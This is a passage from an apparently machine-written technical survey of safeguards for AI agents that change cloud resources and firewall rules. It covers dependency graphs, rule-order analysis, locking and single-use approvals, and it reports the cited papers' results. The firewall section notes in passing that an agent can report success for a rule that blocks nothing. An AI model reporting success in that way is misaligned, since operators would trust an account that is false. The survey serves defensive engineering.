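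### Where the graph comes from

Statesman's builders owned the network and could question every switch. A cloud customer has to assemble a graph from several sources, each with gaps.

The provider's interface is the most authoritative source on which resources are attached to or contained in others, because the provider creates those relations. However, the information can be awkward to get. When Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested agents on Azure in 2025, they found that the web portal showed a diagram of how resources depended on each other, but the command line and programming libraries had no equivalent. An agent using those would need a separate query for each kind of relation.

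Infrastructure-as-code tools build a dependency graph to create resources in the right order. Like a Terraform plan, the graph leaves out anything created outside the tool. Li, Liu and colleagues describe this view as "incomplete within its boundary and blind beyond it".

Dependencies can also be inferred from the list of operations that a provider offers. If creating a machine requires the identifier of a subnet, machines depend on subnets. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) traces such links between operations. To delete one auto-provisioning group, which creates machines automatically, an agent may have to deal with a chain of 12 operations across networking, computing and storage, with 3 required links and 14 optional ones. The paper argues that a language model is unlikely to know such chains from its training. However, the chains only describe kinds of resource. They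 show that a group may depend on a disk image, but an agent has to query the account to find out which image a particular group uses.

Monitoring data can also show how running services relate to each other. *Causely* (2026), a vendor's paper about its own product, describes combining a map of the system with general knowledge of how common faults spread to derive a graph of likely causes and effects. Agents can then consult the graph instead of working out dependencies from raw measurements at every query. The product models quantities such as delay, throughput and queue length, which an unused backup on a disk does not affect.

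### Old information

An accurate dependency graph can be out of date by the time an agent uses it. Suppose a program builds the graph by scanning the account at 10:00 and again at 10:10. At 10:03 a developer attaches an idle disk to a new machine. At 10:04 an agent asks to delete the disk, and the check, which relies on the 10:00 scan, finds nothing that depends on it.

*Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) describes a graph for finding security weaknesses that records both when each node and arrow existed and when the system observed it. In the example, the new arrow would carry the times 10:03 and 10:10, so an investigator could later see that it was not yet in the graph when the check ran at 10:04. A monitor could also use these times before a deletion, rereading the provider's records if its last observation is more than a few seconds old.

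Statesman let each program choose between current values and cached ones up to five minutes old. The program that looked for broken links needed current values, while a firmware upgrade spread over hours did not. For agents, the choice should depend on the operation, because a mistaken restart based on old information wastes a few minutes, while a mistaken deletion may be permanent. Even when the values are current, another agent can add a dependency in the short gap between the check and the change.

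### Dependencies that no interface records

The provider cannot record some dependencies because it does not receive the necessary information. It knows that a disk is attached to a machine, but not that some of the files on it are the company's only backups. The web servers find their database through an address in a settings file that the provider does not read. An accountant may rely on a staging machine for a report downloaded every quarter.

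Firewall rules often hide dependencies too. Rule 1 on the example network gives the range 10.0.1.0/24 instead of naming the web subnet. AWS requires an address range in some cases, because a rule cannot refer to a security group in a peered network in another region. A program can look up a reference by name, but to find the subnet from a range, it has to compare the range with the addresses of every known subnet.

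Traffic records can show some of the remaining dependencies. A few minutes of records would show the web servers connecting to the database on port 5432, but rarer uses need longer records. If a job runs once every 30 days, a randomly chosen week of logs has a 7 in 30 chance, or about 23%, of including it. Resources that matter most in an emergency are among the hardest to find this way, because a standby machine may receive no traffic until the main one fails, and nobody reads a backup until they need to restore it.

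Traffic logs also don't show whether a connection is needed. For the request to stop staging from reaching the production database, the logs might show the staging machine 10.0.3.20 connecting every hour. That could be a test that developers rely on or a forgotten script. A check that refused to interrupt any existing traffic would block the change the engineer asked for, so someone who knows the staging environment has to decide whether the connection is needed.

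The dependencies a graph misses are harder to count than the ones it contains. Sun and colleagues report that Statesman held 1.5 million variables. Li, Liu and colleagues tested their system on six Azure operations to see whether it avoided conflicts and how long it took. Neither result gives the share of real dependencies that the graph includes. An operator can get a partial figure by comparing two sources. If traffic logs show 40 pairs of services in contact and the graph has arrows for 34 of them, it covers 85% of the observed contacts, and the other six need investigation. This comparison would still miss backups that nobody has restored, because they would appear in neither source.

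## How can a new network rule be checked against the rules already in place?

Software can compute the exact effect of a new firewall rule because the device holds the full list of existing rules, and every packet either matches a rule or does not. It is harder to know what effect someone wanted the rule to have.

### One rule in four positions

The firewall on the example network stops at the first matching rule, so a rule's effect depends on the rules above it. Suppose the engineer asks the agent to cut staging off from the database, and the agent writes "deny 10.0.0.0/22 to the database on TCP port 5432". The rule is syntactically valid and covers the staging subnet. But a /22 range fixes only the first 22 bits of an address, so it runs from 10.0.0.0 to 10.0.3.255 and also includes the web servers.

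The existing list has three rules, which leaves four places for the new one.

| Position of the new rule | Source addresses it decides | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Above rule 1 | All 1,024 | The web servers and staging both lose the database |
| Between rules 1 and 2 | 768 (all but the web subnet) | Only staging loses the database |
| Between rules 2 and 3 | 512 (neither web nor staging) | None, because rule 3 already blocked these addresses |
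| Below rule 3 | None | None, because rule 3 matches every packet first |

Only the second position does what the engineer asked. The first takes the website down, which people will notice quickly. The failures in the last two positions are easier to miss, because the device accepts the rule and the agent can report success while staging still has access. If the agent had written 10.0.3.0/24 instead, either of the first two positions would have worked.

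### Overlap, conflict and shadowing

To analyse a list, it helps to treat each rule as the set of packets that meet its conditions. Al-Shaer and Hamed (2004), in *Discovery of policy anomalies in distributed firewalls*, set out to identify every anomaly that the rules of one or several firewalls can produce. Writing Rₖ for the packets that meet the conditions of rule k, the main relations are:

- Two rules overlap if some packet matches both, or Rᵢ ∩ Rⱼ ≠ ∅. They must have values in common in every field. Rules 1 and 2 share a destination and a port but no source address, so they do not overlap and their order makes no difference.
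- Two rules conflict if they overlap and one permits what the other denies. Their order then decides what happens to the packets they share.
- A rule is shadowed if earlier rules with the opposite decision match all of its packets. It never takes effect.

*Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) treats shadowing as an error but other conflicts as warnings only, because administrators often deliberately write a narrow exception above a general rule. Rules 1 and 3 on the example network are such a pair.

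Comparing rules two at a time can miss shadowing. *FIREMAN*, by Yuan, Mai and colleagues, gives an example in which one rule denies the lower half of a subnet, another denies the upper half, and a later rule permits the whole subnet. Neither denial alone shadows the permit, but together they leave it no packets to match. Their tool catches this by tracking the sets of packets that the list has accepted and denied so far, and comparing each rule with those sets.

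These definitions help find suspicious rules, but not decide where a new rule belongs. Al-Shaer and colleagues recommend placing it after any rule that covers a subset of its packets and before any rule that covers a superset. The agent's rule covers every packet that rules 1 and 2 cover, and rule 3 covers every packet that it does, so it goes between rules 2 and 3, where it has no effect. Their rule editor would reject it as redundant, which would at least alert the agent.

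Checking for shadowed rules can't separate the correct change from the harmful one either. If the agent's rule is in the correct position, rule 2 is shadowed, which counts as an error under FIREMAN's definitions, even though the change was meant to stop rule 2 from taking effect. If the agent's rule is at the top, rules 1 and 2 are both shadowed. A program that rejected every change with an error would refuse both versions, and one that ignored such errors would allow the version that causes the outage.

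People get rule order wrong too. Al-Shaer and colleagues asked 12 network administrators to write firewall rules from a stated policy, then counted the anomalies. For a single firewall with about 40 rules, anomalies amounted to about 8% of the rules for experts and 27% for beginners. With three firewalls and about 90 rules, the figures were 18% and 39%. These counts include redundant rules, which do not change any firewall decision.

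### From one list to a whole network

A packet often crosses several firewalls and routers, and a rule permitting it on one device has no effect if another device on the same path denies it. There may also be more than one path. Yuan and colleagues describe a network with two outer and two inner firewalls, in which two of the paths block a certain kind of traffic and a third lets it through to the internal network. Whether the traffic gets in depends on which path the routers choose at the time.

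*Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) describes a general way to check such networks. It treats a packet's header (the part that carries its addresses, ports and other handling details) as a string of bits. A set of packets is written as a pattern of 0, 1 and x, where x stands for either value. For example, the third number of an address in 10.0.0.0/22 is 000000xx in binary. That number is 00000001 for the web subnet and 00000011 for staging.

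The program compares two patterns bit by bit to find the packets that match both. Where one pattern has an x, the result takes whatever the other pattern has. If one pattern has a 0 where the other has a 1, no packet matches both. The overlap between the agent's range and the web subnet is therefore the whole web subnet. The web and staging subnets don't overlap, because they differ in the seventh bit.

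Each router or firewall becomes a function that takes a set of packets arriving at one port and returns the packets that leave, with any changes to their headers and the ports they leave by. To find out whether one machine can reach another, the program does the following:

1. Start with every header the first machine could send.
2. Apply the function of the first device on the path. Packets that the device drops disappear from the set.
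3. Move the remaining packets along the link to the next device and apply its function, and so on to the destination.
4. Repeat this for every path. If no packets arrive by any of them, the machines cannot communicate.
5. If some packets do arrive, work backwards through the functions to find which headers the first machine must have sent.

An operator can test a proposed rule by adding it to a copy of the configuration and running the procedure on that copy. With the agent's rule at the top of the example firewall, the firewall blocks all packets from the web servers to the database on port 5432, so the change would break the website. If the rule is one place lower, those packets still get through.

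Kazemian and colleagues tried their tools on Stanford University's backbone network. The tools took less than ten minutes to find all the forwarding loops, in which packets circle without arriving, and 13 seconds to check whether two subnets could reach each other. That is fast enough for planned maintenance but slow for an agent that makes many small changes.

In *Real Time Network Policy Checking using Header Space Analysis*, Kazemian, Chang and colleagues (2013) attribute the delay in checking rules to the time needed to collect and analyse the whole network's state. They instead worked from the central view that a software-defined network already keeps in its controller, the program that sets the rules on every switch. VeriFlow, another system from about that time, stood between the controller and the switches, worked out which groups of packets a new rule could affect, and rechecked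 only those.

Existing tools such as Batfish can now do much of this checking. Batfish reads the configuration files of routers and firewalls, proves properties of their rules, and compares two versions of a rule list to find an input that they treat differently. Recent research on language models mostly uses such tools to check the model's output. Bilal and colleagues recommend this approach, in which the model clears up ambiguities and drafts a structured change, and separate software makes the final decision on whether the change is correct. They name rule overlap and priority as the most common source of ambiguity, because an operator's request usually leaves out the order that the configuration needs.

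### Xumi: conflicts and what to protect

In *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) describe Xumi, a system they built that turns a written request into firewall rules and checks them against those in place. An ACL, or access control list, is an ordered list of rules like the one on the example firewall. One university operator told them that his team deployed new rules first and fixed conflicts when users complained.

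A language model first translates the request into rules. Xumi gives it a table that matches the names people use, such as "exam areas", with addresses and gateways on the network, because the model cannot determine on its own which addresses a name refers to. An operator reviews every translation and sends back corrections until it is right.

Xumi then looks for conflicts. A simple comparison of the new rule with each existing one produces many false alarms, partly because an earlier rule may already have taken the packets in question. Xumi therefore computes the "truly matched flows" of each rule, which are the packets that get as far as that rule and match it:

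T₁ = R₁, and Tₖ = Rₖ − (T₁ ∪ … ∪ Tₖ₋₁)

If the new rule covers the set of packets N and its decision differs from rule k's, the two rules conflict on N ∩ Tₖ. In the example network, the agent's deny rule conflicts with rule 1 on all the web servers' traffic and with rule 2 on all of staging's traffic. It does not conflict with rule 3, which also denies traffic.

The subtraction matters when a list contains dead rules. Suppose the agent's rule is already in place between rules 1 and 2, and another agent later asks to block staging again. A simple comparison reports a conflict with the old rule that permits staging. But the first agent's rule blocks all of staging's packets before they reach that old rule, so the old rule's truly matched set is empty and Xumi reports no conflict.

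Other false alarms come from rules that cover the same addresses as the new rule but are on firewalls the traffic never crosses. Xumi looks up the routes between those addresses and discards any conflict on an interface that none of the routes uses.

Xumi's filter depends on its list of routes being complete. It could miss a conflict that appears only after traffic moves to a route outside the list, which in the tests held the four shortest routes between each pair of routers. FIREMAN assumes that packets may take any path the cabling allows, because routes shift when a link fails or becomes overloaded, but this assumption makes it raise more alarms.

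Xumi shows the remaining conflicts to the operators and lets them specify in ordinary language which traffic should keep its present treatment. They can use a broad phrase such as "protect all HTTP traffic", and Xumi identifies which conflicts it covers. Ding and colleagues decided against a fixed policy, such as letting the new rule always win, because the right answer depends on business information unavailable to the software.

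In the staging example, the operator would protect the web servers' access to the database. Xumi would write a permit for 10.0.1.0/24, put it directly above the agent's denial and insert the pair at the top of the list. Staging would lose access, but the website would keep working. The original rules 1 and 2 would remain below the new pair, where no packet could reach them. Each such change would make the list longer and harder to read.

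The last stage limits this growth by choosing where to install the rules. A permit must be on every interface along a route, but a denial is needed on only one. Xumi looks for interfaces that many routes share, and omits a rule where the existing rules and another new one already cover its traffic. In the tests, this added 38.8% fewer rules on average than simpler methods.

### How well Xumi worked

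Ding and colleagues tested Xumi, with GPT-4o as its language model, on three artificial networks. One resembled a university campus, one was based on the public map of Microsoft's data centres, and one was six times larger.

| Network | Routers | Requests translated correctly without corrections | Time to check one new rule against a list of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 41 | 98.5% | 0.2 seconds |
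| Cloud | 171 | 90% | 17 seconds |
| Extra-large | 1,026 | 36% | 320 seconds |

The translations were less accurate on the largest network because the table of names and addresses was too large for a single prompt. With at most three rounds of corrections from an operator, every request was translated correctly. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones probably need less help. *Can You Check That?* (Masood and Nofal, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 translated 99.2% of 500 network requests correctly, although the test did not involve a table of that size.

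Checking for conflicts does not depend on the model. Ding and colleagues scored each method by the share of existing rules for which it found exactly the right set of conflicting traffic. Averaged over all settings, Xumi scored 3.33 times as high as a simple comparison. The difference was largest on the campus network with 2,000 rules on each interface, where Xumi scored 16.2 times as high. Since no score can exceed 100%, the simple comparison was correct for at most about 6% of the rules in that setting. The existing rules in these tests were random, and those in real lists may overlap less.

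For a batch of 20 requests on the cloud network, Xumi took about five minutes and found conflicts on 183 lists. A method based on earlier work took 51 minutes and did not check for conflicts. Xumi's time covers translating the requests, detecting conflicts and choosing where to install the rules. It excludes the time operators need to decide which traffic to protect, which could easily be the longest step with conflicts on 183 lists.

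All these results were reported by Xumi's developers, and none were obtained on a live network. The developers also assume that the requests in a batch do not contradict each other, which is reasonable for one team that has discussed the changes but not for several agents working separately.

### Clarify: finding the position by asking

Xumi always adds rules at the top and then makes exceptions. In *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) describe Clarify, a prototype that looks for the right position instead. They argue that even a model that writes perfect rules cannot infer the position from a request that doesn't mention it.

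Of 237 access control lists from a large cloud provider's wide-area network, 69 contained overlapping rules, and 48 of those had more than 20 overlaps. One list had over 100 overlapping pairs. On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 lists had overlapping rules that conflicted.

The campus figure falls to about 18.6% if we exclude pairs in which one rule covers everything the other does, such as a permit for one machine above a general denial. Mondal and colleagues call the remaining overlaps "non-trivial". But the higher figure is a better guide to how often a new rule's position matters, because the lower one leaves out the kind of overlap that caused trouble on the example network, where the agent's rule covers all of rules 1 and 2.

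Clarify separates writing the rule from placing it. A model first writes the new rule on its own, along with a short structured description of what the rule should do. The user reads the description, and Batfish checks that the rule matches it. Clarify's algorithm then finds the position by binary search:

1. Collect the existing rules that overlap the new one, in order.
2. Take the middle one and find an example that the list would treat differently depending on whether the new rule goes above or below it.
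3. Show the user both outcomes and ask which is right.
4. Discard the half of the list that the answer rules out, and repeat.

On the example network, all three rules overlap the agent's denial, so the search starts at rule 2. The first question is whether the staging machine 10.0.3.20 should reach the database on port 5432. The engineer says no, so the new rule goes above rule 2. The second question is whether a web server at 10.0.1.5 should reach the database on that port. The engineer says yes, so the new rule goes below rule 1. Two questions are enough here, and about seven would be enough for a list with 100 overlapping rules.

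The questions are easy to answer because they concern particular connections rather than rule numbers. They also cover the web servers, which the original request did not mention. An agent could answer them itself, but if it misunderstood the network when it wrote the rule, it might answer wrongly for the same reason.

The search works only if a single position can produce the result the user wants. Suppose an engineer wanted to use the same rule to cut off the web servers and leave staging connected. The rule would have to go above rule 1 and below rule 2, which is impossible. Once the engineer answered that staging should keep its access, the search would move down the list and skip the question about the web servers. The engineer would need a narrower rule, but the search would not reveal this.

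Mondal and colleagues call their work "only a toy demonstration". The prototype can add rules only to route maps, the ordered lists that decide which routes a router accepts or announces, and only at the top or bottom of a list. The agent's denial would take down the website if placed at the top and do nothing at the bottom. They tested the prototype by building 14 route maps for three routers in an invented network, which took 33 calls to GPT-4 and 17 questions to the user. GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly the first time, but the rules were simple, and the test did not involve working network operators.

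### Where the invariants come from

Header space analysis can establish that the web servers reach the database, but someone has to specify whether they should. FIREMAN accepts two lists, one of traffic that must always be blocked and one of traffic that must always be allowed. It provides a default list of traffic to block, built from unassigned address ranges and twelve common mistakes that an earlier study found in 37 company firewalls, but no default list of traffic to allow.

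This difference is likely to affect any such tool, because much of what a firewall should block is the same everywhere, and a developer can write it down once for all customers. The connections that must stay open vary from company to company. Unless someone at the company has recorded that the web servers need to reach the database, the agent's rule at the top of the list doesn't violate any stated policy.

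Forbidding every change that interrupts a working connection can't replace invariants, because it would also block the engineer's request. A reachability check can instead show a reviewer which connections a change would alter. The report would list web and staging if the agent's rule were at the top, but only staging if the rule were one place lower. Anyone who had read the request could see that the lower placement was the one to approve.

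Software can derive some checks from the request itself. Masood and Nofal describe two for requests translated into network rules: every address and location in the result must appear in the request, and the number of rules must roughly match the number of things the user asked for. A result that fails either check is certainly wrong, but 5.6% of the results that passed in their tests were wrong too.

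If the engineer had asked to block 10.0.3.0/24 by its address, the first of these checks would have rejected the agent's rule, because the request wouldn't have mentioned 10.0.0.0/22. But neither check compares the new rule with the rules already on the firewall, so both would accept a rule denying exactly 10.0.3.0/24 even if the agent put it below rule 2, where it would block nothing.

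## What happens when several agents change the same resources at once?

Two requests can each pass every check against the current state of a network and still undo each other. Li, Liu and colleagues, who are building a coordination system called CloudWeaver, give the example of two agents working on one virtual machine. Agent A has to destroy the machine permanently, while Agent B has to replace it by destroying and recreating it. Both agents have permission, and either task would succeed on its own.

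If B's deletion reaches the provider first, A's deletion fails because the machine no longer exists. B then creates the replacement, but A is still retrying, and its next attempt destroys the new machine. If A's deletion arrives first, B's fails instead. B sees that the machine is gone and creates the new one, so a machine that someone wanted removed for good is running again. In both cases, the agent whose deletion arrived first has its change undone, although nobody decided that it should.

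Neither agent can learn this from the provider's errors. "The machine does not exist" could mean that A has the wrong name, that someone else has finished A's job, or that B is halfway through a replacement. Azure's message for overlapping changes, which a user posted in Microsoft Learn's *Is there a way to list all operations in progress?*, states that "another operation on this or dependent resource is in progress" and links to that operation's status, but does not name the caller or the purpose. The user wanted to list such operations and "kill them if necessary", but an agent that did so might cancel a colleague's repair. If A's first error had shown that B was replacing the machine, A could have stopped retrying and asked which task should go ahead.

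Slow reasoning makes these collisions more likely. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a language model takes seconds or minutes to reason, while a tool call takes milliseconds. Other agents can change a resource several times after an agent reads it and before that agent acts.

### CloudWeaver's two views of an account

CloudWeaver handles requests from both agents and people's existing tools before they reach the provider interface. Its global graph covers the whole account, but each session, meaning one agent's or person's piece of work, gets a local view of only its own private resources and those explicitly shared with it. An agent that saw everything might build on another session's half-finished machine or mistake that session's cleanup for a fault.

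When the provider reports that a change has finished or failed, CloudWeaver updates the global graph and every affected local view, so a local view is not a separate copy of the cloud.

Before admitting a request, CloudWeaver looks up a rule for that operation and checks the request against the session's view. The resources must be visible in that view, their dependencies must be in place and there must be enough capacity. CloudWeaver then works out which resources and relations the operation would add, alter or remove, and translates them into the global graph, which is the only place it can compare the request with what other sessions are doing.

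### Locks at several levels

A lock on a single machine would not protect it from an agent that deletes its subnet. CloudWeaver therefore uses hierarchical locks, which cover a resource and what it contains. These locks have five modes, and the last column of the table below gives the usual rules for locks of this kind.

| Mode | What the session has | What others may hold on the same resource |
|---|---|---|
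| X | Exclusive access to the resource and everything inside it | Nothing |
| S | Shared access to the resource and everything inside it | S, IS |
| IX | The intention to take exclusive locks further down | IX, IS |
| IS | The intention to take shared locks further down | S, IX, IS |
| NL | No lock | Anything |

Suppose two agents each create a machine in the staging subnet of the example network. Each takes an X lock on its new machine and network card, and IX locks on the subnet, the network and the region above them. Both agents can proceed because IX locks are compatible with each other. If a third agent asks to delete the subnet, it needs an X lock on the subnet, which conflicts with both IX locks. Once the two machines exist and the locks are gone, a dependency check has to stop the deletion instead.

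The locks also have to match the provider's own behaviour. Azure marks a whole network as "updating" while it changes one subnet and rejects changes to the others, according to a 2017 bug report from Apache jclouds, a library for working with several clouds. CloudWeaver must therefore allow only one subnet change per network at a time, even when the changes look independent. Someone has to write rules like this for every provider. Li and colleagues hope to generate most of them from documentation and recorded operations, but have not yet done so.

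### Reserving capacity

Agents that change different resources can also conflict over a shared limit. Suppose a region's quota has 10 processor units free, and three agents request machines that need 6, 3 and 2 units. If each agent checks the quota before any machine exists, each finds enough free units, but the three machines together need 11.

CloudWeaver prevents this with escrow locks, which set capacity aside as soon as it admits a request.

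| Request | Free before | Decision | Free after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units | 10 | Admit | 4 |
| 3 units | 4 | Admit | 1 |
| 2 units | 1 | Refuse | 1 |

The provider can create the first two machines at the same time, because neither request locks the whole quota. If the 6-unit machine fails to start, CloudWeaver releases the machine's reservation. Seven units are then free, and the third agent can try again.

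The order in which requests arrive determines which ones succeed. If the request for 2 had come second, the request for 3 would have failed. Urgency does not affect the reservation, so a developer's test machine could take the last units that a standby database needed.

One operation may need several reservations. A new machine can use processor quota in its region, an address in its subnet and an attachment slot on a shared disk that accepts only two machines. CloudWeaver admits the request only if all three are available.

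### Planning and committing a change

CloudWeaver handles each operation in two steps, so that it does not hold locks while it works out what the operation would do:

1. Plan. It takes a snapshot of the global graph and lists the locks and capacity the operation needs. Many sessions can do this at once.
2. Commit. It checks the plan against the current graph, because something may have changed since the snapshot. It then takes the locks and reserves the capacity. Only if all of this succeeds does it record the change as under way and send the request to the provider.

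When the provider replies, CloudWeaver marks the affected resources as operational or failed. The second check and the locks protect against another agent adding a dependency just after a check, but only for changes that pass through CloudWeaver.

If the commit step fails, the provider never receives the request. CloudWeaver rejects the request, queues it or tries again, depending on the operator's policy. It also returns a report with the disputed resource or limit and the purpose of the blocking operation. The agent is then responsible for replanning. In future work, Li and colleagues want to add an interface that would let an agent submit a whole plan and learn which steps can go ahead, which must wait and which need revision.

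For now, a CloudWeaver transaction covers one operation, but B needs two to replace a machine, a deletion and then a creation. Nothing in the published design links the two, so A might still destroy the replacement after B has finished. A could learn that B had replaced the machine if it checked the graph's history of changes.

### A first test on Azure

Li and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. It uses six Azure operations from three sessions. Session A creates a resource group (a container for related resources) and a network, and session C creates another group and network. Sessions A and B then each add a subnet to A's network, but Azure cannot add both at once.

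| Method | Time | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 33.03 seconds | 6 of 6 |
| Everything that looks independent in parallel | 18.33 seconds | 5 of 6 |
| CloudWeaver | 25.55 seconds | 6 of 6 |

In the parallel run, Azure rejected one of the two subnets. CloudWeaver ran A's and C's work at the same time but handled the two subnets one after the other. It was 22.6% faster than running the operations one at a time.

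The parallel run did not retry the rejected subnet. Many scripts would have, and the paper does not report how long that would have taken, so CloudWeaver's advantage over plain retries is unknown. The test did not cover a full quota or the two agents with one machine, or show whether a language model makes good use of a conflict report. The researchers also checked the locking protocol with TLA+, a language for specifying and verifying concurrent systems, and proved that the protocol cannot deadlock, meaning that sessions cannot wait for each other forever. The proof does not show that the rules for each provider are correct.

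### Simpler arrangements and their costs

One global lock would prevent simultaneous changes, but it would also make unrelated work wait, as the slowest run on Azure did. Terraform uses a smaller version of this lock. According to HashiCorp's *State Locking*, Terraform locks its state file during any operation that could write to it, and stops if it cannot get the lock. If a failure leaves the lock behind, an engineer can remove it by force, but HashiCorp warns against doing so while someone else is still using it.

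Operators can instead divide the account into workspaces, each with its own state file and lock, so that agents in different workspaces do not block each other. But the workspaces may share a quota, or a machine in one may sit in a subnet that another manages. Workspaces also follow lasting divisions such as teams, while an agent's session may last only for one repair that spans several workspaces.

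Relying on the provider's errors requires no setup, and on Azure the error did prevent two conflicting writes. But a provider rejects only requests it cannot carry out, so A was still able to delete B's replacement machine.

Agents can produce a wrong result even if they never write to the same object. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured such a case in *CoAgent*, on a Kubernetes cluster where three services were running a faulty image, the packaged program that each copy of a service starts from. Agent A had to find and repair them. Agent B had to prepare a canary, a trial deployment that later receives a little live traffic, using the same image as one of those services. A listed the services before the canary existed. B read the faulty image and built the canary from it, and two seconds later A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary still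 had the faulty image.

If either agent had finished before the other began, the canary would have been correct. The researchers ran the same pair of tasks under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Time | Canary correct? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 seconds | Yes |
| No coordination | 31.8 seconds | No |
| Locks held until an agent finishes | 53.1 seconds | Yes |
| Restart an agent whose information has changed | 63.7 seconds | Yes |
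| Notify the agent and let it repair its work | 32.8 seconds | Yes |

Locking was slow because both agents began by reading much of the cluster, so each soon held a lock that the other needed. The system broke the deadlock by making B start again. CloudWeaver's locks last for one operation rather than an agent's whole task, which avoids most of this waiting. These shorter locks would probably not have prevented the faulty canary, though, because B had finished creating it before A's repair began.

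### KedgeFlow and the permission that works once

An agent can also conflict with itself. Suppose it asks for two more machines and the reply gets lost. If it sends the request again, the company may end up with four. He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, describe a way to prevent one approval from producing two changes:

1. A trusted controller checks the proposed change and issues a signed grant for that exact operation, target and set of values.
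2. The grant refers to a single-use allowance. If the controller issues a replacement grant, it refers to the same allowance, and the old grant stops working.
3. A gateway checks that the request matches the grant, then marks the allowance as used in a record that all gateways share. Only one request can do this, even if several arrive together.
4. The gateway obtains a credential for the target, checks that the authority is still valid and sends the request. If no reply comes back, it records the outcome as unknown, and the allowance stays used.

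The grant also identifies the particular machine, so it does not cover a later machine with the same name. A's retries would therefore not destroy B's replacement, but the two agents would still conflict over whether there should be a machine at all.

He and Yu made 6,560 simultaneous attempts to claim 82 allowances, and exactly one attempt succeeded for each allowance. When 32 calls with the same grant reached the gateway together, only one change took effect. In another test, the target made the change but returned an error, and the gateway refused a second call even with a new request number. These were the developers' own tests on one computer with a mock target, and they do not show how the system would behave with a real cloud service or after a crash.

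Under this rule, if the gateway crashes after marking an allowance as used but before sending the request, the request is never sent and the agent cannot try again. Someone has to find out what the target did before the controller can safely issue a new allowance. The current version cannot fully recover from such crashes by itself.

KedgeFlow does not coordinate separate allowances. In He and Yu's example, a service needs two of its three machines, and two agents each get approval to take a different one out of service. If both go ahead, only one machine remains. A shared reservation like CloudWeaver's, which KedgeFlow does not have yet, would solve this by treating the spare machine as capacity that the first agent reserves, so the second would have to wait.

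### Could better agents coordinate themselves?

Li and colleagues argue that coordination belongs in the infrastructure, because even a much better model can reason only from the information the system gives it. Lyu and colleagues write of the faulty canary that "no stronger model would act differently", since each step was correct when the agent took it. That is slightly too strong, because agent A's final check listed the new canary and A decided that it was outside the incident. A more careful agent might have looked at the canary's image. But if B had created the canary just after that check, more care by A would not have helped.

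Tests of agents that share resources partly support both sides. In the dining philosophers puzzle, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair, and each needs both neighbouring forks to eat. If everyone picks up one fork, they are deadlocked and nobody can eat. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave the puzzle to models from 2025, with all five philosophers acting at once and unable to talk. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of its games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, compared with 13.3% for random moves.

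A rule about which fork to pick up first cut Gemini's deadlock rate to zero. Three rounds of messages before each move also cut it to zero, while a single round made almost no difference. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the outcome depends on the protocol rather than the model's ability. Their samples were small, with 20 or 30 games per condition, but the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini suggests that the model matters too. The results with messaging also show that agents can resolve a conflict themselves when they have a way to communicate and enough time.

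Training agents to cooperate has not been tested much. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, compared a small model with a version trained on a reward for coordination and found no significant improvement in reward. But they trained it only once, and the reward included a bonus for avoiding deadlock even if no philosopher ate.

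The coding company Cursor eventually had more success with large groups of agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes Cursor's first attempt, in which agents claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Some agents failed to release the lock, and others edited the file without taking it. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that 20 agents slowed to the pace of one to three. Cursor then had planner agents hand out tasks to workers, each with its own copy of the code. It removed an agent meant to merge everyone's work because the workers could resolve conflicts themselves, and it accepted a small, steady rate of errors that a later pass could fix.

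This account comes from Cursor itself and concerns code, which agents can copy, test and restore. Agents cannot each work on their own copy of a live production database and merge the copies afterwards. A ten-minute error in a draft of a web browser is harmless, but a firewall rule missing for that long can take a website down. Agents in a cloud account also share it with engineers, scripts and other companies' agents, which may not coordinate with them on the order of changes.

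Infrastructure can detect a conflict and leave part of the solution to the agent. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) argues for database-like guarantees, but with agents that resolve conflicts by understanding them instead of abandoning their work. CoAgent does this by fixing an order of agents at the start. If an agent changes something that a later one in the order has already read, the system notifies the later agent, which decides whether its work needs repair. Notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones, because otherwise two agents could keep revising their work in response to each other forever.

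Across ten pairs of tasks chosen to conflict, Lyu and colleagues found that uncoordinated agents got the right result in only 13% of runs. With notifications, the success rate was within about 5% of that achieved by running the agents one after the other, and the work finished 1.4 times as fast. In five of 100 runs, the notified agent misjudged whether the change mattered. That may be tolerable when the system can undo the mistake. CoAgent makes any operation it cannot undo wait until every agent earlier in the order has finished, rather than relying on the agent's judgement.

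None of these methods can determine which of two incompatible tasks is the right one. *OpenKedge* (2026) describes comparing proposals before any of them runs. A's proposal would leave no machine and B's would leave a new one, so this comparison could flag the conflict before either agent deleted anything. Whoever is responsible for the machine still has to choose between them, either directly or by setting a priority rule in advance.

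## How often are agents' requests malformed, incomplete or wrong?

Dependency checks, rule analysis and locks all require a well-formed request, which agents do not always produce. Suppose again that an engineer asks an agent to prevent staging from reaching the production database on the example network. The agent's request could go wrong in five ways.

| Fault | Example | Can a rule checker detect it? |
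|---|---|---|
| It does not parse | "Deny 10.0.3.0/33", although an address has only 32 bits | Yes |
| It names something that does not exist | "Delete rule 4", when the list has three rules | Yes, with an up-to-date list of resources |
| It leaves the order or scope of a rule open | "Deny 10.0.3.0/24 to the database", with no position in the list | Yes, but not which position the engineer wants |
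| It is a script whose effects nobody can compute in advance | A script that looks up recent connections to the database and deletes every rule that admitted one | It can recognise a script, but not predict all its changes |
| It is valid but does not do what the engineer asked | "Delete rule 1", which cuts off the web servers and leaves staging connected | Only if someone has written down what the change should achieve or preserve |

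A missing rule position is easy to overlook if the device has a default. For example, the device may add new rules at the end of the list, where this denial would have no effect.

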